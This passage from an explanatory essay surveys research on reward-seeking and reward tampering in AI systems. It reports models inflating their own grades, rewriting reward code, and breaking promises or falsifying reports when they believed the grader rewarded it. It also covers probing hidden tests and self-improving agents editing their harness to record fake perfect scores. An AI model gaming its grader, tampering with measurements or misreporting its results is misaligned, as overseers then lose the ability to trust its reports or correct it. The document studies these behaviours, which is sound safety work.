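*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adds that working out what the grader rewards is useful under almost any reward function. If engineers trained the sorting machine on 50 different jobs, a habit of dropping glass on the left would earn reward in one of them, while finding out what the counter measures could earn reward in all 50. But finding out what the owner wants could also earn reward in all 50, as long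 as the counter measured it correctly.

If Turner is right, trained systems will often find unintended ways to score well but will rarely choose reward over everything they were trained to do. If his critics are right, a capable model's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change, even if its users' wishes stay the same. Both sides expect reward gaming, so a program that passes its tests by hard-coding the answers doesn't show which side is right.

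### When a model's own grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first worked out when controlling the reward channel is always better than doing the task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

- One action, $a_w$, always produces an expected reward of 1.
- No action that works on the task has an expected reward above $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
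- The agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

An agent that always takes $a_w$ earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and no policy can earn more. An agent that works on the task for one step earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ in that step and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. The difference is

$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

If honest sorting could earn at most 0.6 a step, the machine would lose at least 0.4 of reward by sorting honestly for even one step. The lemma holds for any discount because, under its conditions, taking over the counter loses no reward, always works and carries no penalty, so nothing restrains the machine.

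Africa and Ting then created such a situation with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In Control, an external score set the reward. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score still set the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the model's grade set the reward.

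On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. The models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade, where the grade set the reward, and by 0.55 under Honest, where it did not. Overconfidence therefore accounts for more than half of the inflation, and letting the grade set the reward added about 0.37. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

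This is a mild form of reward tampering, since the models corrupted the measurement that set their reward. They didn't have to break into anything, because the researchers had asked them for a grade. The models also need not have been seeking reward. High grades were followed by high rewards, so REINFORCE made high grades more likely, as it would any behaviour followed by high reward. Turner's account and the lemma predict this grade inflation equally well.

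### A limited reward that still went wrong

Some researchers hope that a reward with an upper limit will be safer, because an agent can gain only so much by exploiting it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in two grid worlds. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a task reward for finishing, and more for finishing quickly. It also had three artificial needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. If $h_k$ is the level of each need, the extra reward at each step was

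$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2.$$

Each of the three needs started at 0.5, so $D$ started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Relieving all three at once gave the agent a reward of 0.75. If they then grew back to 0.1 each, the agent lost 0.03, and relieving them again only returned that 0.03. The agent could therefore never get more than 0.75 in total from its needs over an episode.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that set all its needs to 0. Despite the limit, agents with this action learned the key-and-door task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They learned the other task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

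AIXI would have done better than the trained agents once it had learned how the grid worked. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that in every one, an agent could press the reset once or twice, finish the task and earn at least 1.46. That calculation assumes a full view of the grid, which the trained agents didn't have. Still, it shows that the reward didn't favour their failure, since the ideal plan is to tamper and also finish the task.

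The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. They still collected 93% to 96% of the available relief, because even occasional presses kept their needs low. Metoyer suggests that these frequent small rewards overwhelmed the rare reward for reaching the goal, but he didn't test this explanation.

A charge for each press changed the result. These are the figures for one setting of the key-and-door task, with 20 runs for each row:

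| Cost of pressing the reset | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 | – |

Agents with the task reward alone learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, so the artificial needs helped when the agent had to relieve them honestly and did harm when it could reset them. In a simplified grid, the ideal agent stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, which is consistent with the trained agents' change in behaviour between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1. Metoyer expected the trained agents to keep pressing at 0.1 and predicted that only 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. He registered this and other predictions before training, and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed.

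The reset is reward tampering because it changes an input to the reward function. But the agents behaved almost at random, so it is hard to attribute a motive to them. No one would have predicted this failure from an argument about an ideal planner. The experiment used only one learning algorithm. It also let the agents reset without penalty from the start of training, which is the situation Turner warned designers to avoid.

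### From gaming to worse behaviour

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a language model that learned to exploit easy tasks would go on to change its own reward. They trained models on a series of tasks whose scoring they could game, then gave them access to the reward code. Some models rewrote it, which is reward tampering in the strict sense, although no earlier task had taught them to. This happened in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A pure reward maximiser with easy access and little to fear would have rewritten the code nearly every time, so the low rate counts against reward as these models' main goal. The few successes show that gaming can generalise to tampering, but not why the models tampered in those particular trials.

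According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody rewarded the new behaviour directly. It suggests that the model's aims or character changed in a way the reward never specified. The model might have come to value the grader's approval, or it might have learned to act like the kind of AI that cheats, and these two changes could look the same on many tests.

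MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable, for example because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy. The approach makes sense if the harm comes from what a model learns about itself when it cheats, since a model that hacks with permission does not betray the developers.

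*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to teach a model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting this view and trained Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mix of these and ordinary text. According to the paper's full title, such training "does not inoculate against emergent misalignment from reward hacking". The model may not have absorbed the belief deeply enough, or the belief may matter less than what the model does during training.

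### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Telling a model that its grader and users disagree is a poor way to find out which it serves, because the model may recognise the test. One model in Højmark and colleagues' study reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

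They therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Neither set shows a model acting on these preferences. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes the grader wants $f$ and the other party doesn't, the measure is

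$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model would score 100 percentage points if it always followed the grader, 0 if it ignored both the grader and the users, and −100 if it always followed the users. The documents have to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because a model that had only learned the grader's taste might otherwise treat it as the users' taste too.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The version trained to please the grader scored 81 points against the users on short programming tasks. The method identified the right party in most other cases, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version.

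They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often on average. Their choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everybody.

In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then given a task it could complete only with that tool.

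| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

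This is the strongest evidence here against the view that reward only builds habits. A habit of finishing tasks would not fall from 87% to 9% because of what the model believed about its grader. The late checkpoint had some representation of its grader and acted on it, and this tendency grew during training. That looks like a changed goal, but not necessarily AIXI's goal. Following a grader's preferences is not tampering, and in the promise test the model never had to choose between reward and everything else it might care about. One late checkpoint came closer to Turner's definition. When a user asked it for a random odd number, it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. This example was selected, so it shows only that such behaviour occurs.

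The study also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. AIXI is the first kind by definition. The second kind would have no reason to please graders who could no longer affect anything it cared about.

The method has weaknesses too. The evidence of growth comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times before the documents reliably affected behaviour, including by leaving out the tag at the start of each document and the ordinary text, both of which *Shallow Beliefs* used in its main recipe. A model that appears indifferent to its grader may therefore simply not have absorbed the documents.

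The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the first model seems to have learned something broader than a few tricks. Reward gaming and reward-seeking can still occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour scores best.

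Evidence from other systems is less direct. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its early submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This last result suggests that the model was using what it knew about its grader to score well, but it may also have cared about the task itself, just as many students who think about the examiner still want to learn the subject.

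### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

The models in these experiments could not choose how developers would measure or select their successors, but some newer systems can. A language model works as an agent inside a harness, the program that supplies its tools and memory and runs its tasks. Self-improving agents repeatedly edit the harness, test each new version and keep the ones that perform best.

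Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to audit the published records of five systems. They looked for edits that made a version seem better without improving it, or that broke rules such as those on access and record-keeping. One edit replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. The share of iterations in which the model flagged at least one such edit ranged from 18.3% to 84.6% across the five systems.

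These rates are uncertain. On test cases with known answers, the auditor found about 75% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the auditor would have about a 48% chance of flagging at least one. The auditor may make fewer mistakes on ordinary code, because the harmless test edits closely resembled harmful ones.

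In the two systems with the longest runs, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some reported edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The best agents had accumulated an average of 5.2 reported edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 0.3 in AFlow, which had shorter runs.

Some edits falsify a score and so tamper with the measurement that guides selection. Others only break a rule about access or missing records and may not affect the score. Wang and colleagues define all these edits by what changed in the code, regardless of what the agent intended, so an accidental bug can count as tampering.

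Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that an edit served its current utility function before installing it. A system that selects versions by measured performance can keep an edit that produces a false score, because that score makes the new version look better. This can happen even if none of its versions has reward as its goal. Such an edit can also survive if the same iteration included a real improvement and the system kept both.
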